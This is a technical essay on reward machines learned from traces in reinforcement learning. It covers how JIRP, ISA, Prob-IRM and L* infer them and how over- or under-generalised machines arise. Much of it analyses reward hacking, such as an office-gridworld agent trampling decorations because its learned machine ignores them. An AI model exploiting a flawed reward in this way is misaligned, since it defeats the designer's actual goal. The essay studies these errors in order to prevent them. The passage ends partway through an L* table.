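# Errors in learned task automata and how reinforcement learning agents exploit them

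## Reward machines, traces and the two directions of error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that determines this reward. When a task has stages, such as fetching an object and then delivering it, the rule must depend on what has happened so far. A reward machine is a compact way to write such a rule. It is a finite-state machine that reads high-level events as they occur, moves between states, and outputs a reward at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the formalism for machines designed by hand.

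Designing a reward machine by hand is laborious, and for many tasks nobody can write one down in advance, so a line of work from about 2019 onwards infers the machine from recorded event sequences. A finite record leaves out most sequences, so an inferred machine can reproduce every recorded sequence and still reward the wrong thing on unrecorded ones. An agent that trains on the machine has a strong incentive to produce those unrecorded sequences.

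### The agent, its policy and its return

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Discounting makes a shorter route to the same positive reward worth more. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9⁷, about 0.478, if it arrives on the eighth step, and about 0.314 if it arrives on the twelfth.

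A task is Markov if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Tasks with stages do not meet this condition.

### The coffee task

Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate reward machines with an office gridworld, which later papers have also used as a test bed. The agent moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time, on a 12 by 9 grid. Some cells contain a coffee machine, the mail, an office or a decoration, and four others are marked A to D. The agent picks up coffee by entering the coffee machine's cell, delivers it by entering the office, and breaks a decoration by entering its cell. It receives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without breaking any decorations.

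A labelling function L(s, a, s′) assigns each move a label, the set of high-level events that are true at that step. Most labels in the office are empty. A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode, together with the rewards or the final outcome. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and goes down twice into the office. The labels are {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, and the reward is 1. Parac and colleagues call a trace a goal trace if it ends in success, a dead-end trace if it ends in irreversible failure, and an incomplete trace if it ends in neither. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) instead attach a reward to every label,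 so a trace is a pair (λ, ρ) of a label sequence and a reward sequence.

An agent that steps down into the office from the cell just above it gets a reward of 1 if it carries coffee and 0 if it does not. The cell and the action are the same in both cases, so no reward function over cells and actions can express the task, but a reward machine can. In the version that papers on learning mostly use, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the initial state, the transition function δᵤ maps the current state and label to the next state, and the reward function δᵣ maps the current state and label to a number. On a diagram, each arrow carries a guard, which is a logical condition on the label such as "office and not decoration".

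The intended machine for the coffee task, the one that pays exactly as the designer means on every sequence, has four states:

- **Start.** The agent has no coffee yet. A coffee label moves the machine to Carrying, a decoration moves it to Broken, and anything else leaves it where it is. All of these pay 0.
- **Carrying.** An office label without a decoration moves the machine to Delivered and pays 1. A decoration moves it to Broken and pays 0. Anything else is a self-loop, a transition back to the same state, and pays 0.
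- **Delivered.** The task is over. Every label is a self-loop that pays 0.
- **Broken.** This is the reject state, which stands for permanent failure. Every label is again a self-loop that pays 0.

Toro Icarte and colleagues draw success and breakage as terminal states, which end the episode. Parac and colleagues mark accepting and rejecting states separately, as do Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*. The reject state matters in a learned machine because an agent that has just trampled a decoration can still walk on to the office with its coffee, and only the Broken state prevents it from getting the reward.

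### Pairing the two states

We can remove the history dependence by defining the state as the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of the agent's cell and the machine's current state. When the agent takes action a and lands in s′, the probability of that move is p(s′ | s, a), as before. The machine then moves deterministically to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The machine's next state and the reward depend only on the current pair and the step just taken, which is the Markov condition. In the office example, 108 cells and four machine states make 432 pairs, and standing above the office with the machine in Carrying is now a different state from standing there with it in Start.

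Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in this enlarged process as in the original task, so ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning apply unchanged. Q-learning estimates the return of each action in each state and converges on an optimal policy if it tries every action in every state often enough. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a cell.

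The enlarged process has the same properties even when the machine is wrong, so an algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy will find one that is optimal for the wrong task.

### What a fit to the traces leaves open

Xu and colleagues call a machine H consistent with a sample if H(λ) = ρ for every trace (λ, ρ) in it, meaning that H outputs exactly the recorded rewards when given the recorded labels. When a sample records only the outcome of each trace, Parac and colleagues similarly require goal traces to finish in the accepting state, dead-end traces in the rejecting state, and incomplete traces in neither.

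Fitting the recorded traces is a weak condition. Suppose the record contains two traces from the office. In one, the labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {office} earn 0, 0, 0, 1. In the other, {}, {office} earn 0, 0. A machine with a single state cannot fit both, since it would have to give both 1 and 0 for {office}. Two states are enough, and 8,192 two-state machines over five labels (empty, coffee, office, mail, decoration) with rewards of 0 or 1 fit both traces. Each of these differs from every other on at least one label sequence. None is the intended machine, which needs three states even after Delivered and Broken are merged. Half of the 8,192 switch state at every empty label, so crossing two empty cells and then entering the office earns 1 without any coffee.

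Say that a machine pays for a label sequence if it outputs a positive reward on the last label. Let W be the set of sequences that the intended machine pays for, and Ŵ the set that the learned machine pays for. There are two ways for the sets to differ:

- The learned machine is over-generalised if Ŵ \ W is not empty, that is, if it pays for some sequence that the intended machine does not pay for.
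- It is under-generalised if W \ Ŵ is not empty, that is, if it withholds payment from some sequence that deserves it.

The definition uses the reward at the last label of a sequence, so it counts repeated reward as an error. A machine that rewards a first delivery and then a second one also rewards the longer sequence, which the intended machine does not. The definition ignores the size of the reward, so a machine that gives 5 wherever it should give 1 has neither kind of error.

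A single machine can have both directions of error. One of the 8,192 machines, with states Start and Carrying, is an example. Coffee moves it from Start to Carrying. In Carrying, the office gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to Start, and mail also returns it to Start but gives a reward of 0. Every other transition is a self-loop with a reward of 0.

| Labels, leaving out the empty ones | Intended machine | Learned machine | Error |
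|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | pays 1 | pays 1 | none |
| coffee, decoration, office | pays 0 | pays 1 | over-generalised |
| coffee, office, coffee, office | pays once | pays twice | over-generalised |
| coffee, mail, office | pays 1 | pays 0 | under-generalised |

This machine reproduces both recorded traces. Only a trace on which its output differs from the intended machine's would rule it out, and the record might not contain one.

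Xu and colleagues call a label sequence attainable if the agent can produce it with positive probability, and they point out that two machines may differ on sequences the environment never permits. Such differences are harmless, so only the set differences among attainable sequences matter. In one of their tests, a vehicle must stop at intersections on ordinary roads and must not stop on priority roads. In a typical run, the learned machine differed from the true one but agreed with it on every attainable sequence. A difference that is harmless on one map may still matter on another, because moving the decorations or opening a door makes other sequences attainable.

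### When an error becomes exploitation

An error in a learned machine does no harm until a policy runs into it. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π on the intended machine and Ĵ(π) its expected return on the learned one. Let π̂ be the policy that training on the learned machine produces, ideally the one that maximises Ĵ. Then π̂ exploits the error if it scores well on Ĵ but some other available policy has a higher J. The difference in J measures the damage.

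Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work with a broader notion. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot may clean any of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is not hackable, since it never strictly prefers a worse plan. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

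Their results cover finite processes with Markovian rewards, so comparing a learned machine with the intended one requires tracking both at once, in states of the form ⟨s, u, û⟩, where û is the state of the learned machine.

Suppose the learned machine is decoration-blind, meaning that it is the intended machine without its Broken state, so decorations change nothing. Suppose also that the quickest delivery takes eight steps and crosses a decoration, while the quickest one that avoids decorations takes twelve. On the learned machine, the eight-step route earns 0.478 and the twelve-step route earns 0.314. On the intended machine, they earn 0 and 0.314. The two machines rank the routes in opposite orders, so the rewards are hackable, and the best policy for the learned machine earns nothing on the intended one.

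A mail-rejecting machine under-generalises instead. It treats decorations correctly but moves to Broken if the agent enters the mail cell with coffee in hand. A learner can produce such a machine by sending every transition that its data do not determine to a sink state. Suppose this time that the eight-step route is clean and runs through the mail cell, with a twelve-step detour around it. Under the learned machine, the short route returns 0 and the detour 0.314, whereas the intended returns are 0.478 and 0.314. These rewards are hackable too, but the agent still delivers its coffee, only later, which lowers its intended return by about 0.16. Under-generalisation can do more harm than this. If the mail cell fills the only doorway to the office, the agent receives no reward to learn from and never delivers the coffee.

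Hackability is easy to establish, which limits what we can learn from it about a learned machine. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or if one of them values all policies equally. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two such sums with genuinely different weights will rank some pair of neighbouring policies in opposite orders. The decoration-blind machine is therefore hackable even in an office whose decorations stand in far corners. Some policy crosses a decoration and delivers in twenty steps, another avoids the decorations and takes twenty-two, and the two machines rank them oppositely. An agent that trains on the machine will follow neither policy, but will take the shortest route, which crosses no decorations.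 Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

An agent that tracks only the learned machine sees ⟨s, û⟩ and cannot condition its actions on u. Its policies are a subset of those over ⟨s, u, û⟩ that is too small for the theorem to apply. For infinite policy sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a useful unhackable proxy exists and one where it does not. For finite sets, such as the deterministic policies, they prove that one always exists. A learned machine may therefore be safer than the theorem suggests, but a designer cannot use these results to determine whether a particular machine is.

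A later definition sets a threshold instead. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy must first correlate with the true reward relative to a reference policy, and it is hackable if its optimal policy then earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The paper's traffic example uses typical human driving as the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. In the office, let the reference be a person who delivers coffee and never touches a decoration. The decoration-blind machine and the intended machine give the same reward for everything this person does, so the two rewards correlate perfectly. The learned machine is still hackable, because its optimal policy earns a true reward of 0. The mail-rejecting machine is hackable only if the person's deliveries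 earn more than the detour, as they would if the person walked through the mail cell.

### Memory, or source of reward

How much harm these errors can do depends on where the reward comes from once the learned machine is in use. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) use the machine mainly as a memory. In one of their test environments, the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two other rooms, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. They show three machines that all define this reward. The smallest predicts the reward perfectly but is useless because its states don't record where the cookie might be. They therefore search for a machine whose states help to predict what the agent will observe next. The agent chooses its actions from its observation and the machine's state, and it can ignore the machine's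 reward outputs because the environment still provides the reward.

If such an agent uses the decoration-blind machine purely as memory, it will confuse carrying coffee after a breakage with carrying it when nothing has been broken. Its value estimates will mix the two cases, and it may well perform badly. But it can't collect false reward, because every delivery that follows a breakage earns a real reward of 0.

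Many methods fall somewhere in between. Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, keeps separate value estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every step, using the reward the machine would have given in each state. This requires reward outputs, which Toro Icarte and colleagues set to the averages of the rewards observed so far. Xu and colleagues, who infer the machine and the policy together, use the environment's reward to update the estimates for the machine's current state and the learned machine's outputs to update those for every other state. A false reward in the learned machine can therefore enter the agent's estimates through the updates for states the machine was not in, even though the update for the current state uses the correct reward.

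In the most extreme case, the learned machine is the only source of reward. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a machine from states and policy information, without observing any rewards, labels or machine states. If an agent then trains on such a machine and receives no real reward, nothing in its training can reveal an error in the machine. The trampling route earns a reward of 0.478 every time, and nothing in training discourages the agent from taking it.

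Researchers disagree about what a learner should assume about sequences it has not seen. Some would choose the smallest machine that fits the traces and rely on further experience to correct it. Others would ask a teacher about any sequence whose reward the traces do not determine. A more cautious position is that the learner should not reward an unfamiliar sequence until it has evidence that the sequence deserves it.

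## The view that experience will correct the smallest fitting machine

On one view, a learner's first assumption about unseen sequences matters little if the learner can revise the machine later. The learner infers the smallest machine that fits the traces so far, and the agent trains on that machine. When a real reward contradicts the machine, the learner infers another.

The first machines in such a series are usually wrong, but the case for the method is that training exposes their errors. Suppose a machine over-generalises and rewards office visits without coffee. An agent that trains on it will tend to walk straight to the office, where it will receive no reward from the environment. Exploiting the error therefore produces a trace that contradicts the machine. An error that the agent can never encounter stays in the machine but does no damage. The designer need not answer questions about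 hypothetical sequences or list prohibitions in advance, but the environment must keep giving the true reward, or at least the true outcome, while the agent trains.

One reason to prefer the smallest machine that fits the data is that experience can refute it. A small machine has to treat many histories alike, so it makes predictions about unrecorded sequences. A machine that stored every trace and gave a reward of 0 for everything else would also fit, but it would carry nothing over to new sequences. Xu and colleagues liken the preference for small machines to Occam's razor and base a convergence proof on it.

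### Joint inference of the machine and the policy

Their algorithm is called JIRP, for joint inference of reward machines and policies. It maintains a current machine H, a table of value estimates for each state of H, and a sample X of stored traces, which is empty at the start. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs an episode of fixed length. At each step it usually takes the action with the highest estimate in the table for the machine's current state. With a small probability ε it takes a random action instead.
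2. The episode yields a trace (λ, ρ) of labels and real rewards. The algorithm runs H on λ and compares the output H(λ) with ρ.
3. If the two sequences agree, the algorithm discards the trace and goes on with the same machine.
4. If they differ at any step, the trace is a counterexample, and the algorithm adds it to X.
5. The algorithm infers a new machine that fits every trace in X and has as few states as possible.
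6. It resets all the value tables and returns to the first step with the new machine.

Most of the computational difficulty is in the fifth step. Deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits a sample is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues propose using a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For k = 1, the algorithm writes a formula that has a solution exactly when some one-state machine fits X. If the solver finds no solution, the algorithm tries k = 2, then k = 3, and so on. The first solution describes a machine's transitions and rewards, and this machine is minimal because every smaller size has failed. But the solver returns only one solution, and many other machines of the same size may also fit X.

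### The coffee task, one trace at a time

The office without decorations is small enough to work through by hand. If we also ignore empty labels, the only labels left are coffee and office. The intended machine has three states: Start, Carrying and Delivered.

Suppose the initial machine has one state and always outputs a reward of 0. Until the agent makes a delivery, every episode has a total reward of 0, as the machine predicts, so the algorithm stores no traces. The agent may enter the office without coffee hundreds of times before its first delivery, but the sample will contain none of those episodes.

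The first delivery, coffee then office with rewards 0 and 1, is a counterexample. A machine with only one state can fit it by giving a reward of 0 for coffee and 1 for office, but this machine rewards any office visit.

The next time the agent enters the office without coffee, the machine outputs 1 and the environment gives 0. The algorithm stores the trace office (0). No one-state machine can fit both traces, so the new machine needs two states. Coffee must now lead from Start to Carrying, and office must output 1 in Carrying and 0 in Start. The two traces don't determine the rest of the machine, so 16 two-state machines fit them. In half of these, the first office visit moves the machine to Carrying, so an agent that enters the office twice collects a reward without fetching coffee. The trace office, office (0, 0) rules these machines out.

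Eight machines remain, and some of them handle a second coffee incorrectly. In some, it returns the machine to Start, so coffee, coffee, office gives no reward. In others, the second coffee itself gives a reward of 1. The trace coffee, coffee, office with rewards (0, 0, 1) rules out both errors. The two remaining machines differ only in what happens after the first delivery, so the learner would be finished if every episode ended there.

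However, JIRP's episodes have a fixed length, so the agent can keep acting after a delivery. The later rows of the table cover this case.

| Trace added | Rewards | Fewest states that fit | Machines of that size that fit | An error that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | pays for any office visit |
| office | 0 | 2 | 16 | pays for a second office visit without coffee |
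| office, office | 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | a second coffee resets progress |
| coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | pays again for staying near the office |
| coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | pays for every delivery |
| coffee, office, coffee, office | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 12 | an early office visit cancels the task |

The last row shows that progress isn't steady. Among two-state machines, the traces had settled that an office visit without coffee leaves the machine in Start. With a third state available, the same visit may lead there instead. In one of the 12 machines, an agent that looks into the office before fetching coffee can never earn anything for the rest of the episode. Three more traces leave only the intended machine:

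- office, coffee, office (0, 0, 1)
- coffee, office, office, coffee, office (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- coffee, office, coffee, coffee, office (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

That makes nine traces in all. A learner whose solver happened to return a better machine at some stage would need fewer.

### What a wrong machine does to the estimates in the meantime

Between one counterexample and the next, the agent trains on a machine that may be wrong. Suppose that the machine is in state v, the agent takes action a in cell s and reaches s′, and the label is ℓ. The agent then moves its estimate for the current state, qᵛ(s, a), towards

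r + γ max qᵛ′(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that the environment gave, v′ is the machine's next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. For every other machine state w, the agent moves q^w(s, a) towards a target of the same form, but with the reward that the learned machine outputs on reading ℓ in w.

These extra updates make learning faster. An agent that enters the office without coffee learns from the real reward that the visit is worth nothing in Start. In the same step, it also learns from the machine that the visit would be worth 1 in Carrying.

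They can also introduce false reward. Suppose the algorithm is using one of the eight machines from the third row of the table, in which a second coffee gives a reward of 1. When the agent first reaches the coffee machine, the update for Start correctly uses 0, but the update for Carrying uses 1. According to the estimates for Carrying, the best plan is then to step off the coffee machine and back onto it, because this brings reward sooner than walking to the office. When the agent tries this, the environment gives 0 where the machine outputs 1. This mismatch is a counterexample, and the reset in the sixth step then clears the false estimate.

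An agent has no comparable incentive to test a machine in which picking up a second coffee returns the agent to Start. It will pick up coffee twice, and discover that the delivery still earns 1, only if it acts at random or its estimates are still poor.

### Why the corrections come to an end

Xu and colleagues prove that the series of machines is finite. Call the true machine A, the samples X₀, X₁, X₂, … and the machines that the algorithm infers from them H₀, H₁, H₂, …. The proof has four steps:

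1. Each counterexample is new. Hᵢ fits every trace in Xᵢ, so a trace that contradicts Hᵢ cannot already be in Xᵢ.
2. No machine recurs. The trace that refuted Hᵢ stays in the sample for good, and every later machine has to fit it.
3. The machines never shrink. If Hᵢ₊₁ had fewer states than Hᵢ, it would also fit the smaller sample Xᵢ, so Hᵢ would not have been minimal.
4. The machines never outgrow A. The true machine fits every sample, so the smallest machine that fits has at most as many states as A.

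If we limit outputs to the finite set of rewards that occur in the task, there are only finitely many machines of A's size or smaller. The algorithm cannot infer the same machine twice, so it eventually stops inferring new ones.

The number of candidates may still be huge. With three states, the five labels of the full office and rewards of 0 or 1, a machine has 15 combinations of state and label. Each combination has three possible next states and two possible rewards, which gives 6¹⁵ machines, or about 470 billion. The version with two labels has 6⁶ machines, or 46,656, and nine traces were enough to identify the intended one. The proof shows that the series ends but gives no useful estimate of how soon.

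We still have to show that the last machine is right. If it disagreed with A on some attainable sequence, it would also disagree on one of bounded length. The agent always has some chance of selecting each action, so it would eventually produce this sequence if its episodes were long enough. That would give another counterexample, but we assumed that none were left. So the last machine agrees with A on every attainable sequence, and Q-learning then converges to an optimal policy by the standard results.

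### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that the learner finds a truly minimal machine each time. A learner that only fitted its sample would also run out of counterexamples eventually, because episodes of fixed length allow finitely many label sequences, but five labels and 1,000 steps allow 5¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. With minimality, the bound on the number of counterexamples depends instead on the size of the true machine. The result also extends to sequences longer than an episode, which a learner that only fits its sample could still get wrong.

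The theorem's other explicit condition is that each episode lasts at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. The exponential comes from restricting the comparison to attainable sequences. Labels alone do not reveal where the agent is, so the proof builds an automaton that tracks the set of cells the agent could be in, and there can be 2^|M| such sets. Two finite automata that differ must do so on some sequence shorter than their combined number of states.

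For an office with 108 cells and a three-state machine, the formula gives 2¹¹¹ − 1, or about 2.6 × 10³³ steps per episode, which is more than any experiment could run. The bound is a worst case, and the longest trace in the coffee example contains five events, which an agent can produce in a few dozen steps. Shorter episodes may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The result also holds only in the limit of infinitely many episodes. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes each action its estimates disfavour with probability 0.025. The probability that it follows a detour against those estimates for eight steps in a row is then about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per attempt, so the detour will eventually occur, but too rarely for a designer to wait for it.

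### The 2019 experiments

Xu and colleagues compared JIRP with two baselines in three simulated environments, with ten runs of each method. One baseline was Q-learning with an extra bit for each label, which recorded whether the agent had encountered that label. The other was a hierarchical method in which a controller chose among subtasks and neural networks chose the individual moves.

The first environment was the residential area with priority roads, and episodes lasted 100 steps. JIRP converged to an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, while both baselines still earned almost no reward after up to two million. The rule is especially hard for the first baseline, because a bit that records whether the car has ever stopped gives little information about whether it has stopped at the current intersection.

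The second was an office with four tasks, such as delivering coffee and then fetching another coffee for the front desk. Each move had a 0.05 probability of slipping to either adjacent cell. With episodes of 1,000 steps, JIRP converged within 150,000 steps, while the baselines reached 60% of the optimal average reward within 200,000. The third was a 21 by 21 grid modelled on Minecraft, where the agent gathered materials and used tools in a prescribed order. JIRP converged within 400,000 steps, while the baselines reached 50% of the optimum within 600,000 according to the detailed results, or 60% according to the paper's introduction.

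These were good results for 2019, and they measure real reward, so the policies were not merely exploiting errors in the learned machines. But the theorem doesn't explain them, because the episodes were far too short for it to apply. Xu and colleagues also found the SAT approach too slow for large problems and replaced it with a faster heuristic that merges states but does not guarantee a minimal machine. They acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee fails for this version. They kept the guarantee for two other changes, collecting counterexamples in batches and carrying value tables over between equivalent states of successive machines. With batching, the agent keeps using a refuted machine until the batch is complete, which took up to 30 episodes in the office.

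The experiments also provide little evidence about how the learner should choose among machines that fit. Neither baseline learned a machine, so the comparison shows the value of having one but not how much choosing the smallest contributed.

### Learning from outcomes

JIRP compares rewards step by step. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use the same loop for tasks in which the learner knows only how each trace ended. Their method, ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata), learns an automaton with an initial state, an accepting state and a rejecting state, and no transition leads out of the last two. The three kinds of trace constrain it in different ways:

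- **Goal traces** force the learner to include a route to the accepting state. They say nothing about what the route should require. If the data held only goal traces, an unconditional transition from the initial state to the accepting state would fit them all, and the automaton would treat every episode as a success from its first step.
- **Incomplete traces**, which must stay out of both special states, force the learner to put conditions on the route and to add intermediate states.
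- **Dead-end traces** force a route to the rejecting state. Until the data contain one, ISA leaves that state out of its search.

Outcomes constrain a machine less than rewards do. ISA can fit the goal trace "coffee, office" and the incomplete trace "office" with a single transition from the initial state to the accepting state, under the guard "coffee". The automaton accepts as soon as the agent has coffee, and it is still in the accepting state when the agent reaches the office. The corresponding reward traces forced JIRP to add a second state. For ISA, only the further incomplete trace "coffee" rules out the single-transition automaton. The transition then cannot fire on coffee alone or on office alone, but it must fire somewhere in the goal trace, so ISA has to add an intermediate state. Parac and colleagues supply such traces automatically by cutting goal and dead-end traces short and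 adding the prefixes as incomplete examples, partly to prevent over-generalisation.

ISA begins with the three basic states and no transitions. After each counterexample, it uses a logic-based learner to search for an automaton of the current size that fits all the stored traces. If none exists, it adds one state and tries again. The result has the fewest states possible, given a limit on the number of alternative transitions between any two states. In practice, ISA starts learning only after the first goal trace. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that in tasks with many ways to fail, the learner otherwise spent its time refining the routes to the rejecting state.

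After every step, ISA also checks whether the automaton's state matches the environment. There is a mismatch if the agent succeeds when the automaton isn't in the accepting state, fails when it isn't in the rejecting state, or the episode continues when it is in either state. If ISA finds a mismatch, it stores the trace so far, infers a new automaton and ends the episode.

The timing of the check matters because ISA's version of Q-learning takes all its rewards from the automaton, including the reward for the current state. The reward is 1 for entering the accepting state and 0 otherwise. If the automaton accepts too early, the check detects the mismatch before the agent updates its estimates, so the false reward on that step is never used. The check doesn't keep false rewards out of the estimates for the automaton's other states.

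Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that ISA can go through only finitely many refuted automata if the search space is finite and contains the target. The reason is again that ISA can't return to an automaton once it has been refuted. The theorem limits the number of corrections, but it doesn't show that the agent will produce the traces that prompt them.

### How many traces it takes

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran ISA 20 times on each task. Each office run had 10,000 episodes of at most 250 steps, spread over 50 random layouts. Runs in a larger crafting world, which has no dead ends, used 100 layouts. The table gives average numbers of stored traces and total learning times, recorded with a hierarchical agent that learns a separate policy for each guard.

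| Task | Goal traces | Dead-end traces | Incomplete traces | Time to learn automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 s |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 3.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 18.9 s |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 1.6 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 163 s |
| Obtain a gem (crafting world) | 1.2 | none | 115.6 | 6,179 s |

The coffee task needed fewer than nine traces on average, even with decorations and irrelevant events in the data. The number of goal traces roughly matched the number of different routes to success. Most of the other traces were failures and unfinished episodes, which helped narrow those routes down. For tasks of this size, it seems reasonable to hope that a handful of corrections will be enough.

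This view looks less reasonable for longer tasks. The gem task has five subgoals, and its smallest automaton has eight states. The learner had two hours for each inference but timed out in nine of the 20 runs, so the figures in the last row leave out the hardest cases. In the runs it finished, the agents performed about as well as agents with a handwritten automaton.

Each correction can also set the agent back. In one coffee run, ISA learned an automaton at around episode 300. An agent that used ordinary Q-learning over automaton states lost all its estimates and took some time to recover. The hierarchical agent recovered quickly because it could keep the policies it had already learned for guards.

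### Errors that no trace contradicts

Some errors remain even after unlimited exploration. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe an office in which the agent cannot reach the office cell without first passing a coffee machine. The smallest automaton for the coffee task has a single transition with the guard "office". This automaton is over-generalised because it ignores coffee, but no episode in this office can provide a counterexample.

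The error is harmless here, because an agent that heads for the office picks up the coffee on the way, but it would matter in a building with another entrance. This is one reason Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train on many layouts at once. However, their layouts are random, so they may not include one that would reveal the mistake.

In a second example, the set of events includes one that means "goal achieved". The smallest automaton accepts as soon as this event occurs. It is correct on every trace that can occur, in any layout, but it contains no subgoals. It therefore gives the agent no help with the order of the task, which was one of the reasons for learning an automaton. To exclude such automata, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest adding impossible traces as negative examples. The agent would have to work out which traces are impossible, a problem they leave to future work.

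### Later versions of the loop

Recent learners still use this loop, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) applies it to rewards that vary randomly. The learner can handle some counterexamples by adjusting the rewards on existing transitions, but it must infer a new machine when a counterexample contradicts the structure of the current one. If such a structural counterexample exists and episodes are long enough, the agent finds one with probability 1.

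Parac and colleagues apply the loop to unreliable event detectors. Their learner, Prob-IRM, tracks the probability that the machine is in each state, and it infers a new machine when the agent produces a trace that the current one probably does not accept. It no longer requires an exact fit. Instead, it minimises the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for each example that the machine does not fit.

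Finite penalties for misfitting a trace change the convergence argument. In JIRP and ISA, one trace can rule out a machine for good, because every later machine must fit that trace. With finite penalties, a machine that misfits the trace may still have the best score. Parac and colleagues note the related risk that the learner will dismiss a rare but valid trace as noise. They therefore generate extra examples from the current machine, so that the learner retains what it has learned when the matching traces become rare. But the current machine also labels each extra example as a success or a failure, so if it over-generalises, some of these examples will repeat its mistake.

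## The view that a teacher should be asked what the traces leave open

A learner that relies on experience finds out about a sequence only when the agent produces it. In active learning, the learner chooses a sequence and asks a teacher about it. The teacher may be the designer, a demonstrator or a computer program. The case for asking is that infinitely many automata fit any finite set of examples, as Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *L*LM*. More examples of the same kind won't narrow the choice if the remaining automata all agree about them.

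One well-chosen question can rule out many of the machines that fit the traces. The two office traces in the first section left 8,192 two-state machines. Suppose the learner asks whether the labels {}, {}, {office} earn a reward. Half of the machines give a reward of 1 and half give 0, so the answer "no" removes 4,096 of them. Thirteen questions that each halved the number of remaining machines would leave one. The intended machine isn't among the 8,192, so further answers would eventually rule out that one too, and the learner would move on to machines with three states.

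Asking can also reveal a prohibition before anybody breaks it. If the designer says that the trace "coffee, decoration, office" earns nothing, the learner gets information about decorations that an exploring agent could get only by stepping on one.

### Angluin's L* on the coffee task

The standard algorithm for learning by questions is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It assumes a teacher who can answer two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner presents one sequence and asks whether it belongs to the target set. For a reward machine, this can mean asking whether the sequence's last label earns the reward. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample.

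L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a history, meaning a sequence of labels so far, and each column is a possible continuation. The entry is 1 if the history followed by the continuation earns a reward on its last label. Histories with identical rows have the same future as far as the answers show, so L* treats them as the same state. It proposes a machine once the table meets two conditions:

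- The table is closed if adding one label to the history for any state gives a row that already belongs to some state. Every transition then has a destination.
- It is consistent if histories with identical rows still have identical rows after any further label.

If the office has only two labels, coffee and office, L* starts with the empty history and the empty continuation and queries each label on its own. Neither gives a reward, so the first machine has one state and always outputs 0. The teacher rejects it and returns the counterexample coffee, office. L* adds this sequence and its prefixes as rows. The empty history and "coffee" have the same entry, 0, but visiting the office gives a reward of 1 after coffee and 0 at the start. To separate them, L* adds the continuation "office" as a column.

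The second machine has three states: Start, Carrying and Paid. Any label read in Paid leads back to Start, because no question so far distinguishes a finished task from one that hasn't begun. In this machine, an agent could deliver a coffee, step into the office again, and then deliver another coffee for a second reward. The teacher returns the labels coffee, office, office, coffee, office as a counterexample, since the last one earns 0 in the true task. L* adds the new prefixes as rows and then needs one more column, "coffee, office", to tell a finished task from one that hasn't begun.

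| History | No continuation | Office | Coffee, office | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | Start |
| coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 | Carrying |
| coffee, office | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paid |
| coffee, office, office | 0 | 0 | 0 | Finished |

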